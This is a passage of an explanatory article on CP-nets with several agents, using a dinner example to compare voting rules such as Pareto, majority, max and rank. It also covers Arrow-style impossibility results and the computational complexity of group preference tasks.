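# CP-nets with Several Agents: Combining, Comparing and Reasoning with Conflicting Conditional Preferences

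## What is a CP-net, and what changes when several agents each have one?

A CP-net, or conditional preference network, is a compact record of what one agent prefers when every option combines several choices. It consists of a graph and a set of small tables, whose entries correspond to everyday remarks such as "with fish, I prefer white wine". The formalism dates from 1999, and *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) gives the standard account of it. Boutilier and colleagues had in mind software that acts on the wishes of people with little patience for long interviews, such as recommender systems, product configurators and a viewer for medical records. The agent may also be an organisation or a robot. When several agents each have a CP-net over the same choices, their networks will usually conflict. Working out what the group prefers is then a problem for social choice theory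 (the study of collective decisions) as well as for computer science.

### Features, outcomes and tables

Features are the choices that make up an option. Each feature has a finite set of values, and an outcome assigns one value to each feature. For example, a dinner might have two features: Main, which can be meat (m) or fish (f), and Wine, which can be red (r) or white (w). The four outcomes are then mr, mw, fr and fw.

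A guest could rank four dinners, but ranking every outcome becomes impractical as the number of features grows. If each feature has two values, n features give 2^n outcomes, which is 1,024 for ten features and more than a million for twenty. *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (Lukasiewicz and Malizia, 2018) uses the example of California, where people also voted on eleven referenda on the day of the 2012 presidential election. Eleven yes-or-no questions have 2,048 joint answers, too many for a voter to rank.

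A CP-net avoids the list by using the fact that most preferences depend on only a few other features. For each feature X, the agent names the features that affect her preference over X's values. These are X's parents, and the graph has an arrow from each of them to X. For every combination of the parents' values, she gives a strict order over X's values, which forms one row of X's table. A feature with k binary parents needs 2^k rows, so the CP-net stays small only while each feature has few parents. Twenty binary features with at most two parents each need at most 80 rows in total.

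Here are the networks of three guests. The sign ≻ means that the guest prefers what stands on its left.

| Guest | Table for Main | Table for Wine | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | m ≻ f | with m: r ≻ w; with f: w ≻ r | Main → Wine |
| Bob | with w: f ≻ m; with r: m ≻ f | w ≻ r | Wine → Main |
| Carol | f ≻ m | r ≻ w | none |

The guest list comes from *mCP nets* (Rossi, Venable and Walsh, 2004), in which three friends disagree only about the main dish and agree on which wine goes with it. The conflict in the tables above is deliberately greater. Alice's network is the opening example in Lukasiewicz and Malizia's paper.

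Every row holds *ceteris paribus*, "all else being equal". Boutilier and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Hansson, who told his wife while furniture shopping that a round table is better than a square one. He meant tables of similar height, wood and price, not that any round table beats any square one. Similarly, Carol's row f ≻ m compares fr with mr, and fw with mw. It does not compare fw with mr, because those dinners also differ in wine.

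### Flips, dominance and incomparability

Each row of a table compares only swaps, which are pairs of outcomes that differ in exactly one feature. Comparing other pairs requires linking swaps together. A flip changes the value of exactly one feature, and it is improving if the new value ranks above the old one in the row that matches the current values of that feature's parents. An outcome x dominates an outcome y if some chain of improving flips leads from y to x.

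Alice's tables allow four improving flips. She prefers meat to fish whatever the wine, which gives fr → mr and fw → mw. She prefers red wine with meat (mw → mr) and white with fish (fr → fw). The chain fr → fw → mw → mr passes through all four dinners, so Alice's order is mr ≻ mw ≻ fw ≻ fr.

Bob prefers white wine to red whatever the main dish, which gives mr → mw and fr → fw. He prefers fish to meat with white wine (mw → fw) and meat to fish with red wine (fr → mr). The chain fr → mr → mw → fw gives the order fw ≻ mw ≻ mr ≻ fr.

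Two chains of improving flips lead from mw, Carol's worst dinner, to fr, her best. She can improve the main dish first (mw → fw → fr) or the wine first (mw → mr → fr). No chain connects fw and mr in either direction, so the two are incomparable for Carol.

Dominance can also be defined without flips: x dominates y if x is above y in every complete ranking of the outcomes that respects every row of every table. Boutilier and colleagues proved that the two definitions are equivalent for acyclic networks, whose arrows never lead back to where they started. Two rankings respect Carol's tables: fr ≻ fw ≻ mr ≻ mw and fr ≻ mr ≻ fw ≻ mw. They order fw and mr differently, which is all it means for the two outcomes to be incomparable. Carol may prefer one of them, but her tables don't imply which. Treating the pair as a tie would add a claim of indifference that she never made.

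Incomparability is easy to get wrong. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) gave four language models, since superseded, lists of stated comparisons and asked whether one item ranked above another. When no chain of comparisons connected the two items, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended either to reject the input as faulty or to force an answer with a makeshift rule, such as counting arrows. GPT-5.2 and the open model OSS-120B instead stopped searching too soon and called pairs incomparable when a chain did connect them.

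Under these definitions, a fault in a parent is in one sense worse than a fault in its child, a consequence that Boutilier and colleagues call somewhat surprising. Alice prefers mw, which has the wrong wine for its main dish, to fw, which has the right wine but the wrong main dish. Nobody asked her whether the main dish matters more than the wine. Her preference follows from the unconditional row m ≻ f in her tables, because mw and fw differ only in the main dish.

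The priority does not extend to several faults at once. In a three-course example from Boutilier and colleagues, the diner prefers a meat main to a fish main. He prefers fish soup with a meat main and vegetable soup with a fish main. He also prefers white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup. Suppose one dinner has a meat main, vegetable soup and white wine, so the soup is wrong for the main and the wine is wrong for the soup. Another has a fish main, vegetable soup and red wine, so its only fault is the main. The network does not rank these two dinners.

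Alice's network therefore doesn't suit someone who only wants the wine to match the food and puts neither first. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) describes such a diner, who prefers meat given red wine and red wine given meat, and fish given white wine and white wine given fish. The arrows between food and wine now run both ways and form a cycle. The preferences are still coherent, since mr and fw each dominate mw and fr, and neither mr nor fw dominates the other. Both are optimal, meaning that nothing dominates them, but neither is the optimum, which would have to dominate every other outcome.

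Other cyclic tables are inconsistent. Suppose a diner prefers red wine with meat and white with fish, but also prefers fish if the wine is red and meat if it is white. Then mr → fr → fw → mw → mr is a chain of improvements, so mr is better than itself. This cannot happen in an acyclic network.

Acyclic networks cannot fit every possible ranking. With two binary features there are only twelve of them, according to *Uniform Random Generation and Dominance Testing for CP-Nets* (Allen, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2017). Four have no arrow, like Carol's, four have an arrow from the first feature to the second, and four have an arrow from the second to the first. Together they fit 16 of the 24 possible rankings of the four dinners. The other eight rankings put two dinners with nothing in common in first and second place, such as mr ≻ fw. Three features allow 488 acyclic networks and four allow 481,776,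 but the number of possible rankings grows far faster.

Boutilier and colleagues defended the restriction to acyclic networks partly by saying that they found it hard to think of natural cyclic examples. That defence seems weak, because the matching diner looks natural enough. The computational case for the restriction is much stronger, and nearly all the work on groups assumes that each member's network is acyclic.

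### Finding the best outcome

An acyclic network always has exactly one optimal outcome, which is also the optimum, and finding it takes almost no computation. The procedure, which Boutilier and colleagues call the forward sweep, goes through the features once, parents before children, and gives each feature its best value in the row that matches the values already chosen for its parents. For Alice it sets Main to m and then, from the row for meat, Wine to r. For Bob it sets Wine to w and then, from the row for white, Main to f. Carol's two features can go in either order, and the result is fr.

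The proof applies the same sweep to an arbitrary outcome, replacing each value in turn with the best one available. Every replacement that changes a value is an improving flip, and the sweep ends at the same outcome wherever it began, so a chain of improving flips leads to that outcome from every other. The sweep takes one step per feature, even though the number of outcomes is exponential in the number of features.

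The sweep also works when circumstances fix some of the values. If the kitchen has only fish, Alice's best dinner is fw, and if only red wine is left, Bob's is mr. In the medical viewer, a physician's network ranks ways to display scans and notes. The reader clicks to fix how a few of them are displayed, and the program uses the sweep to choose the best display for the rest.

The sweep cannot handle a ban on a combination. If the restaurant can serve fish or red wine but not both together, Carol has two candidates left, fw and mr, and choosing between such candidates requires comparing outcomes with each other.

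### Comparing two outcomes

Comparing the two outcomes of a swap requires looking at only one table. For an arbitrary pair of outcomes, we have to find a chain of improving flips or show that none exists. This can be hard because the chain may need more flips than there are differences between the outcomes. For the diner in the earlier soup example, a meat main with fish soup and red wine dominates a fish main with fish soup and white wine. But changing white wine to red makes the meal worse while the soup is fish, so the chain must first change the soup to vegetable. It then changes the wine to red and the main to meat, and finally changes the soup back to fish. This takes four flips, although the meals differ only in the main and the wine.

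Tree-shaped networks, in which no feature has more than one parent, limit such detours. For binary features, Boutilier and colleagues give a method that starts from the supposedly worse outcome and works up from the bottom of the tree. It sets aside any feature at the bottom that already has its target value, then flips a remaining feature that can improve while nothing below it can, and repeats. The answer is yes if every feature is set aside, and no if features remain but none can improve. The method never has to reconsider a flip, and the number of steps grows at most with the square of the number of features.

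Some shortest chains are that long, so no method that writes out the whole chain can do better in general. *The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (2018) nevertheless cites a linear-time result for trees, so it must be possible to answer the question without listing the flips.

Once features have several parents, a search can make the wrong flip. Improving one parent first may make the target reachable while improving another makes it unreachable, and an improving flip on a binary feature cannot simply be undone. Boutilier and colleagues showed that the problem is then NP-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No fast general method is known for NP-hard problems. The problem is NP-hard even in networks with at most one directed path between any two features. Their proof used features with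 up to six parents, and Lukasiewicz and Malizia later reduced this to three. The difficulty rises further when networks have cycles. Goldsmith and colleagues proved that the problem is then PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no limit on time.

A companion paper, *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (Lukasiewicz and Malizia, 2022), listed two questions as open. The first was the exact difficulty for features with more than two values. The second was whether, in every acyclic binary network, a dominance claim has a proof short enough to check quickly. Allen and colleagues had conjectured that the longest chain needed on n binary features has (n + 1)²/4 flips, rounded down. If they are right, the answer to the second question is yes.

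These are worst-case results, and typical cases look much easier. Allen and colleagues examined every comparison in every acyclic binary network with up to four features, more than 123 million in all. In the four-feature networks, when one outcome dominated another that differed from it in two features, two flips were enough 95 percent of the time. Results from random samples with up to 15 features were similar, with chains on average only slightly longer than the number of differences. It therefore seems reasonable to expect most comparisons to take little computation, but the networks were random. Nobody has tested this on human preferences, and the same researchers point out that no records of real people's CP-nets exist.

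Sometimes a query that takes less computation than a dominance test is enough. For any two outcomes of an acyclic network, one pass over the features establishes at least one direction in which dominance fails. Boutilier and colleagues show that this suffices to sort a list of products so that no item stands below one that it dominates, which may be all a shop needs. A vote needs more information, because if the host knows only that fw does not dominate mr for Carol, she may either prefer mr or have no stated preference between the two, and these are different votes.

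### What several agents add

Rossi and colleagues call a collection of m CP-nets, one for each agent, an mCP-net. It is also called a profile. The most visible difficulty is that the agents' tables conflict. For example, Alice always wants meat and Carol always wants fish. Such conflicts arise in any election, but CP-nets also bring difficulties that a vote over a short list of candidates does not have.

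One difference is that the agents' dependencies can conflict. Alice needs to know the main dish before she can choose a wine, while Bob needs to know the wine before he can choose a main dish. Each network is acyclic, but their arrows form a cycle when combined in one graph. If the host asks about the main dish first, Alice and Carol can answer at once, but Bob has to guess which wine will follow. A profile is called O-legal if one order of the features suits every agent, so this profile is not O-legal. Alice and Bob would have this problem even if they wanted the same dinner.

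With several agents, some may disagree about two outcomes that another cannot compare. Bob prefers fw to mr, Alice prefers mr to fw, and Carol's tables don't rank the two. Carol therefore supports neither dinner over the other, but she isn't indifferent between them. The voting rule determines whether her position counts as an abstention or as an obstacle to change, and this can change the group's verdict on a dinner.

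Finally, some features may matter only to some agents. In Rossi and colleagues' original dinner example, each guest also gets either cheese or dessert, and Bob wants whatever Alice is having. Bob's own choice is a private feature, ranked only in his network. Alice's choice is visible to him, meaning that he does not rank it but his preference table for his own choice depends on it. The main dish is a shared feature because several guests rank it.

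Rossi and colleagues allow for this with partial networks, in which an agent leaves some features unranked, and they adjust the meaning of a flip. Suppose both have cheese and Alice switches to dessert. Bob still has cheese, but it has gone from his first choice to his second, so for him the switch is a worsening flip. If a change in an unranked feature affects none of an agent's tables, the agent is indifferent to it, so a partial network can have several optimal outcomes. Lukasiewicz and Malizia instead have every agent rank every feature, as Alice, Bob and Carol do above.

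Such a profile can serve quite different purposes. The host may have narrowed the menu to two dinners and want to know whether the group prefers one to the other. This requires a dominance test for each guest and a rule for combining the results, so any difficulty in the individual comparisons carries over to the group comparison.

The host may instead need to choose one dinner to serve. The forward sweep quickly finds each guest's favourite, but here the guests have different favourites (mr, fw and fr). A group can have several optimal outcomes and no optimum, which never happens to a single agent with an acyclic network. The guests can vote on complete dinners or on one feature at a time. Voting by feature replaces long chains of flips with simple votes on values, but it is complicated by Alice's and Bob's arrows pointing in opposite directions.

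A caterer who feeds the same three people every week, with different supplies each time, would rather have one network for the whole group and run the sweep on that. Building this network is a separate problem from choosing a dinner. Ali, Ogundare and colleagues note that, for one natural measure of quality, finding the best such network is known to take exponential time. They show that a very simple method comes within a factor of 4/3 of the best for a class of networks that includes all trees.

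Measuring how far apart two guests' preferences are can also be useful when there is nothing to decide, for instance to seat people with similar tastes together. The caterer might also use a distance between networks to find the network with the smallest total distance to the guests' networks. Any such measure has to quantify how much guests differ on the pair fw and mr, where Alice and Bob hold opposite views and Carol has stated none.

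## When does a group prefer one outcome to another?

Rossi and colleagues use a procedure called global voting to find the group's preference between two complete dinners, such as mr and fw. Each agent's network determines that agent's vote, and a voting rule combines the votes. Rossi and colleagues proposed five voting rules, which give quite different answers for the same three guests.

### How an agent votes

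An agent who ranks every feature can prefer outcome x to outcome y, prefer y to x, or find the two incomparable. Partial networks also allow indifference, which takes some care to define. In the cheese-and-dessert example, Bob's choice is private, so Alice's network leaves it out and she ignores it when comparing outcomes.

A change in an unranked feature is an improving flip for an agent if it raises the rank of the agent's current value in every table that depends on that feature, and a worsening flip if it lowers the rank in every such table. If every rank stays the same, the flip is indifferent. For example, if Bob could also have fruit, and it was his second choice whatever Alice has, he would be indifferent to what she orders while he is eating fruit. All other changes are incomparable flips. Alice's switch from cheese to dessert, for instance, might lower the rank of Bob's cheese but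 raise that of his coffee, and then his tables don't imply whether the switch is good or bad for him.

An agent prefers x to y if a chain of improving and indifferent flips leads from y to x and at least one of them is improving. The agent is indifferent between x and y if a chain of indifferent flips connects them. If neither holds in either direction, the outcomes are incomparable. With only cheese and dessert on offer, Bob has two optimal outcomes, one where both guests have cheese and one where both have dessert. He finds them incomparable, rather than being indifferent between them, because getting from one to the other takes a worsening flip and then an improving one.

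### The five rules

Suppose m agents compare outcomes x and y. Let "for" be the number who prefer x, "against" the number who prefer y, "incomparable" the number for whom x and y are incomparable, and "indifferent" the number who are indifferent between them.

| Rule | The group prefers x to y if |
|---|---|
| Pareto | for + indifferent = m |
| Majority | for > against + incomparable |
| Max | for > max(against, incomparable) |
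| Lexicographic | the first agent who is not indifferent, in a fixed order of importance, prefers x |
| Rank | rank₁(x) + … + rankₘ(x) < rank₁(y) + … + rankₘ(y) |

In the last row, rankᵢ(x) is the length of the shortest chain of improving flips from x to agent i's best outcome, or to the nearest one if there are several. Optimal and optimum are defined for each rule as before. For example, a majority-optimal outcome is one that no other outcome beats under the majority rule.

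The Pareto rule requires consensus. Rossi and colleagues point out that it can protect privacy, since the host may only need to ask whether anyone votes against a change. Their version lets indifferent agents go along with the others. Lukasiewicz and Malizia instead require every agent to strictly prefer x, so for = m.

The two versions of the rule differ only when someone is indifferent. Suppose Alice prefers cheese to dessert, and the group is choosing between an outcome where both guests have cheese and one where Alice has cheese and Bob has dessert. Bob prefers the first and Alice is indifferent, so the original version favours the first and the later version leaves the pair unordered. The two versions give the same results for complete networks, which never produce indifference between two different outcomes.

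The lexicographic rule also depends heavily on indifference. If Alice is the more important guest, Bob's view counts wherever she is indifferent, and the best outcome is cheese for both. If Bob is the more important guest, cheese for both and dessert for both are incomparable for the group because he cannot compare them, even though Alice clearly prefers one to the other. With complete networks, the group's order is the same as the first agent's, so the rule is of little use for the three guests and their wine.

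### The dinner

The guests' orders give these votes on the six pairs of dinners.

| Pair | Alice | Bob | Carol | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mr or mw | mr | mw | mr | mr |
| mr or fr | mr | mr | fr | mr |
| fw or mw | mw | fw | fw | fw |
| fw or fr | fw | fw | fr | fw |
| mw or fr | mw | mw | fr | mw |
| mr or fw | mr | fw | incomparable | none |

The agents don't all agree on any pair of dinners, so the Pareto rule ranks no dinner above another and all four are Pareto optimal. Three of them had to be, because each is some agent's favourite and no agent prefers another outcome to its favourite. Every profile of acyclic networks therefore has a Pareto-optimal outcome. A Pareto optimum is much rarer, because every agent must prefer it to every other outcome, which happens only when all the agents share the same favourite.

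The majority rule narrows the choice to mr and fw. Each of them beats both mw and fr, but neither beats the other, so both are majority optimal and neither is the optimum. The host still has to choose between meat and fish, but the wine will match the dish in either case.

The max rule gives the same result here. Lukasiewicz and Malizia note that majority and max always agree for up to three agents. With three votes, a single supporter can't outnumber both the opponents and the undecided, so an outcome needs two votes under either rule. The rules can differ with four agents. If a fourth guest, Dan, has the same tables as Alice, then two guests prefer mr to fw, Bob prefers fw, and Carol cannot compare them. Now mr beats fw under the max rule, because 2 is greater than 1, and becomes the max optimum, but it does not beat fw under the majority rule, because 2 is not greater than 1 + 1.

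Carol's position on this pair thus counts differently under each rule. The majority rule counts her with the opposition. If she were indifferent instead, mr would win by 2 to 1. The max rule counts the undecided as a separate group, which makes change easier. For example, 34 agents out of 100 are enough if the rest split evenly between opposition and incomparability.

Because the max rule counts the undecided separately, a guest can help x win by deciding against it. Suppose two of four guests prefer x to y and the other two cannot compare them. Then x does not win, because 2 is not greater than 2. If one of the undecided guests decides that she prefers y, the count becomes two for x, one against and one undecided, and x wins. This seems a good reason to avoid the max rule wherever incomparability is common, as it is with CP-nets.

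The rank rule picks a different dinner. Alice can reach her favourite, mr, in one improving flip from mw or fr and in two from fw. The other guests' ranks are found the same way.

| Dinner | Alice | Bob | Carol | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fr | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| mr | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| fw | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| mw | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The winner is fr, which loses every pairwise vote by 2 to 1. It is also the worst of the four dinners for both Alice and Bob.

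### Majorities can go in a circle

The three guests have majority-optimal dinners, but other groups may have none. The group relations are antisymmetric, meaning that x and y can never each beat the other. This excludes only cycles of two outcomes, and longer cycles remain possible when a relation is not transitive. Rossi and colleagues claimed that optimal outcomes always exist under all five rules because antisymmetry excludes all cycles, but they note in the same paper that majority and max may not be transitive.

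Lukasiewicz and Malizia settled the matter with four agents and two binary features. Write a and ā for the values of the first feature, and b and b̄ for those of the second. The agents' orders are:

- Agent 1: āb̄ ≻ āb ≻ ab ≻ ab̄
- Agent 2: āb ≻ ab ≻ ab̄ ≻ āb̄
- Agent 3: ab ≻ ab̄ ≻ āb̄ ≻ āb
- Agent 4: ab̄ ≻ āb̄ ≻ āb ≻ ab

Each order is the previous one with its first outcome moved to the end, and each comes from an acyclic network with a single arrow. If we read āb̄ as mr, āb as mw, ab as fw and ab̄ as fr, the first agent has the same preferences as Alice.

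Everyone except agent 2 prefers āb̄ to āb. Everyone except agent 3 prefers āb to ab, everyone except agent 4 prefers ab to ab̄, and everyone except agent 1 prefers ab̄ to āb̄. Every outcome therefore loses to another by 3 to 1, so none is majority optimal. None is max optimal either, because an outcome that beats another by majority also beats it under the max rule.

This is the Condorcet paradox, in which majorities of consistent voters form a cycle. It occurs here even though the networks are acyclic, with only two features and no incomparable pairs. Pareto, lexicographic and rank voting always leave at least one optimal outcome, so the original claim holds for those three. But they offer little guidance in the four-agent cycle, because all four outcomes are Pareto optimal, each has a rank total of 4, and the lexicographic result depends entirely on which agent comes first.

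### What rank measures

Rank seems to be an unreliable measure of how little an agent likes an outcome. In the dinner example, Alice's worst dinner, fr, has rank 1, while fw has rank 2 although she prefers it. This happens because, as Lukasiewicz and Malizia proved, the rank of an outcome in an acyclic binary network is just the number of features on which it differs from the agent's favourite.

The first half of the proof shows that the rank of an outcome x is at least the number of features on which x differs from the favourite, because any chain from x to the favourite must change each of those features at least once.

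The rank also cannot be higher than the number of differences. Starting from x, the forward sweep visits each feature once and sets it to its value in the favourite. Every change is an improving flip, so the sweep produces a chain with exactly one flip for each difference. Lukasiewicz and Malizia state the result for binary networks, but this argument also works when features have more than two values.

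The result makes rank voting simple for a group. The total rank of x is the number of times an agent's favourite differs from x on a feature. We can minimise this total one feature at a time by choosing the value that appears most often in the agents' favourites. Two of the three favourite dinners (mr, fw and fr) have fish and two have red wine, so the rule selects fish with red wine.

The host could get the same result by asking each guest for one favourite dinner and counting dishes and wines separately. The winner is therefore quick to compute, and it is always unique when the number of agents is odd and the features are binary. But the rule ignores everything else in the networks. Alice's network has an arrow from Main to Wine because she wants white wine with fish, and rank voting ignores this because her favourite dinner is meat with red wine. A guest who preferred meat and wanted red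 wine with everything would count in the same way.

### Rank can overrule everyone

Rossi and colleagues state a theorem that if one outcome beats another under the Pareto rule, it also beats it under the majority, lexicographic and rank rules. This is true for the majority and lexicographic rules but false for the rank rule. If two guests both have Alice's network, they both prefer fw to fr, but the rank totals are 4 for fw and 2 for fr, so the group prefers fr under the rank rule.

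In that example the winner is still mr, which both guests like best. Rossi and colleagues also inferred that a rank-optimal outcome is always Pareto optimal, but a counterexample needs a slightly larger group. Suppose three neighbours vote on a pool, a library and a car park. Of the pool and the library, the first neighbour wants both, the second wants only the pool, and the third wants only the library. All three want the car park unless both other projects go ahead. Their favourite outcomes are therefore pool and library, pool and car park, and library and car park. Each project appears in two of the three favourites, so rank voting selects all three projects. Yet every neighbour prefers building just the pool and the library to building all three.

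The problem is that different majorities support the pool and the library, and the neighbours who favour a car park do so only because they expect one of these projects to fail. This profile is O-legal because everyone can decide on the car park last, so an unsuitable ordering of the features is not the cause.

Rank voting can go wrong more badly still. Take three features A, B and C with values 0 and 1, and write outcomes in that order, so that 110 means A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0. The agents have these networks:

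| Agent | Unconditional preference | Second feature | Third feature | Favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C = 0 | A different from C | B equal to A | 110 |
| 2 | A = 0 | B different from A | C equal to B | 011 |
| 3 | B = 0 | C different from B | A equal to C | 101 |

Agent 1 wants A = 1 if C = 0 and A = 0 if C = 1, and wants B to match A. The other two agents have the same preferences with the features rotated. Agent 2 wants B = 1 if A = 0 and B = 0 if A = 1, and wants C to match B. Agent 3 wants C = 1 if B = 0 and C = 0 if B = 1, and wants A to match C.

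Each feature has the value 1 in two of the three favourites, so rank voting selects 111, which differs from each favourite on one feature and has a total of 3. But agent 1 prefers 000 to 111, because she can get from 111 to 000 in three steps that are each an improvement for her. While C is 1, she wants A to be 0 (111 → 011). She then wants B to match A (011 → 001), and finally she wants C to be 0 (001 → 000). By symmetry, the other two agents also prefer 000 to 111.

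The rest of agent 1's flips complete her order: 110 ≻ 100 ≻ 000, then 010 and 001, which are incomparable, then 011 ≻ 111 ≻ 101. The rank winner, 111, is second from the bottom for her, and 000 is third from the top. Both outcomes hold the same positions for the other agents, and no outcome ranks above 000 for more than one agent. So 000 is the majority optimum, beating 111 unanimously and every other outcome by 2 to 1. Its rank total is 6, the highest of all eight outcomes, so rank voting places it last.

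This also undermines the suggestion by Rossi and colleagues to try the Pareto rule first and fall back on another rule, such as rank, for the many pairs that Pareto leaves unordered. In the example, Pareto puts 000 above 111 but doesn't order 111 and 110, or 110 and 000. Rank puts 111 above 110 and 110 above 000, so the combined procedure produces a cycle.

*Preference Aggregation with Incomplete CP-nets* (Haret, Novaro and Grandi, 2018) extends the voting rules to agents who have filled in only part of their tables. It measures rank by the longest chain to an undominated outcome instead of the shortest. For acyclic networks, this change restores respect for unanimity. If an agent prefers x to y, a chain leads from y to x, and we can attach it to the longest chain from x to an undominated outcome. So y has a higher rank than x for every agent who prefers x to y.

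The dinner totals become 3 for mr, 3 for fw, 4 for mw and 6 for fr, which agree with the majority verdicts. In the three-feature example, 000 moves from last place to first with a total of 6, and 111 falls to last with 15. But counting the differing features no longer works. For the incomplete networks that Haret and colleagues study, even comparing two such ranks for a single agent is PSPACE-hard.

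### Is any of the rules fair?

Each rule has now produced an awkward result, and Arrow's theorem from social choice theory gives a reason to expect this. The theorem concerns methods that take any rankings the agents submit of at least three options and turn them into one group ranking. If such a method respects unanimous preferences, and if the group's order of two options depends only on how the agents order those two, then one agent is a dictator whose preferences always prevail.

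Rossi and colleagues argue that the theorem does not directly apply to mCP-nets. Agents and groups can both leave outcomes incomparable, and a CP-net cannot express every ranking. They therefore test their rules against five conditions adapted from Arrow:

- Freeness: the rule can produce any order of the outcomes.
- Transitivity: if the group prefers x to y and y to z, it prefers x to z.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's verdict on x and y depends only on the agents' votes on x and y.
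- Monotonicity: an agent who switches to supporting x cannot make x do worse.
- Non-dictatorship: the result depends on more than one agent.

By their account, the Pareto rule meets all five. Majority and max fail transitivity, and the lexicographic rule can make the first agent a dictator. Rank fails independence. In the dinner example, it puts fr above fw, by 2 to 3. Suppose Alice now prefers white wine with meat as well as with fish. She still prefers fw to fr, and nobody else's preferences have changed. But her favourite is now mw, and the totals become 3 for fr and 2 for fw, so her new taste in wine with meat has reversed the group's ranking of the two fish dinners.

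Rossi and colleagues acknowledge that the Pareto rule has a serious drawback, since it orders fewer pairs than any of the other rules. It leaves the host's four dinners entirely unordered. The claim that the rule is free also needs qualification. If all agents rank both the main dish and the wine, the rule can produce a complete ranking only when everyone already holds that ranking. No CP-net over these two features can express a ranking that starts mr ≻ fw, so the rule can't produce a complete ranking that starts that way. Rossi and colleagues reply that a single feature with four values can replace the two binary ones. This allows any ranking, but only by listing whole dinners, which defeats the purpose of a CP-net.

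Non-dictatorship is also a weak requirement. Under the Pareto rule, every guest can block a preference, although none can impose one. *Aggregating partially ordered preferences* (Pini, Rossi and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes three degrees of power. A strong dictator's order always becomes the group's order. A dictator's strict preferences always become the group's, but the group may also order pairs where the dictator has no strict preference. If a weak dictator prefers x to y, the group either agrees or leaves the two incomparable, so every guest is a weak dictator under the Pareto rule. Under the lexicographic rule, the first guest is a dictator but not a strong one, because others decide where she is indifferent.

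Pini and colleagues then prove a version of Arrow's theorem for incomplete orders. With at least two agents and three outcomes, any rule that satisfies unanimity and independence has at least one weak dictator, provided that the group's order is always transitive and that either all the outcomes at the top are tied with each other or all those at the bottom are. If there are no ties, this means the order has a single best or a single worst outcome. Any method that expressed the group's preferences as another acyclic CP-net would meet this condition, since such a network always has a single best outcome.

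How bad it is to have weak dictators depends on how many there are. If everyone has a veto, the group decides by consensus. But if we applied the Pareto rule to Alice and Bob and ignored Carol, the result would still satisfy unanimity and independence, and Alice and Bob would be weak dictators while Carol had no influence. *Classification aggregation* (2026) describes a similar result that Gibbard found in 1969. When agents submit rankings that may contain ties and the group's order may be incomplete, only oligarchies satisfy unanimity and independence. In an oligarchy, a fixed set of agents has the power to settle or block comparisons.

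Pini and colleagues' theorems assume that agents can submit any incomplete order, but CP-nets can express only some of these orders, so neither theorem applies directly to mCP-nets. Restricting what agents may submit sometimes removes an impossibility, so a better rule than these five might exist for CP-nets. Pareto and lexicographic voting have weak dictators, majority and max are not transitive, and rank violates both independence and unanimity. Max also fails Pini and colleagues' stricter definition of monotonicity, which covers an agent who switches from preferring y over x to finding them incomparable. Under max, this switch can make x stop winning.

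The majority rule comes closest, because its only fault is that it can be intransitive, and for some groups it is always transitive. Pini and colleagues generalise a condition due to the economist Amartya Sen. The condition is that, however each agent's order is extended to a full ranking that respects it, any three outcomes include one that no agent ranks first among the three, or one that no agent ranks second, or one that no agent ranks third. When this condition holds, the majority relation is transitive.

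Alice, Bob and Carol meet the condition. Among mr, mw and fw, no guest ranks mw first, however we complete Carol's order. Among any three dinners that include fr, no guest ranks fr in the middle. This is why their majority verdicts form no cycle. The four-agent cycle violates the condition because, among āb̄, āb and ab, each outcome is ranked first by at least one agent, second by another and last by another.

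Pini and colleagues give a second condition, for agents who rank very little. It rules out any agent with a chain of three outcomes x ≻ y ≻ z. It never applies to agents with complete acyclic networks over two or more features, because an outcome that differs from the favourite on two features is two improving flips away from it, and these flips form such a chain.

A similar result holds for rules that select a set of winners without producing a group order. Pini and colleagues require that an outcome wins alone if it is everyone's sole favourite, and that raising the winners in an agent's order never stops them from winning. With at least two agents and three outcomes, these requirements again imply a weak dictator, here meaning an agent who always has at least one top outcome among the winners. With acyclic CP-nets, this agent's favourite therefore always wins, alone or with others. One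 rule that meets the requirements makes every agent's favourite a winner, so all agents are treated equally. For Alice, Bob and Carol, it selects mr, fw and fr, excluding only meat with white wine.

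## How hard is it to compute the group's answer?

Four dinners make only six pairs, so the host can work out the majority preference for each pair by hand. Twenty binary features produce about 550 billion pairs, so she needs a method that skips nearly all the comparisons. Whether one exists depends on the voting rule and on what she wants to know. When Rossi and colleagues proposed their rules in 2004, they had only brute-force algorithms for most tasks, and these take exponential time. Lukasiewicz and Malizia have since determined how hard nearly every task is.

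### Searches within searches

A problem is in the class P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Deciding whether mr is Alice's favourite dinner is in P, because the forward sweep takes one step per feature.

The class NP covers questions of the form "is there a …?" where a computer can quickly check any proposed answer. For example, "is there a chain of improving flips from fw to mr?" is in NP as long as the chain isn't too long to write down. Finding a chain may take a huge search, but checking one only requires looking up each flip in a table. The class co-NP covers the opposite questions, where a "no" answer has a proof that is quick to check. For example, "is it true that no outcome is better than x for everyone?" is in co-NP, because an outcome that everyone prefers to x, together with a chain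 for each agent, proves that the answer is no.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Most computer scientists believe that P, NP and co-NP are all different. If they are right, no problem that is complete for NP or co-NP can be solved in polynomial time.

Some questions about groups contain one search inside another. To answer "is there an outcome that no other outcome beats?", a computer has to search through the candidates and, for each one, search through its rivals. Questions with this pattern make up the class Σ₂, on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The class Π₂ has the reverse pattern, as in "for every other outcome, are there chains showing that x beats it?" The third level adds another search, so a question in Σ₃ has the form "is there an A such that, for every B, there is a C that meets some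 condition?"

Two more classes appear in the results. Θ₂ contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time if it can also get instant answers to NP questions, where the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the input size. D₂ contains the problems that amount to one Σ₂ question and one Π₂ question, where both answers must be yes.

### Four rules and five tasks

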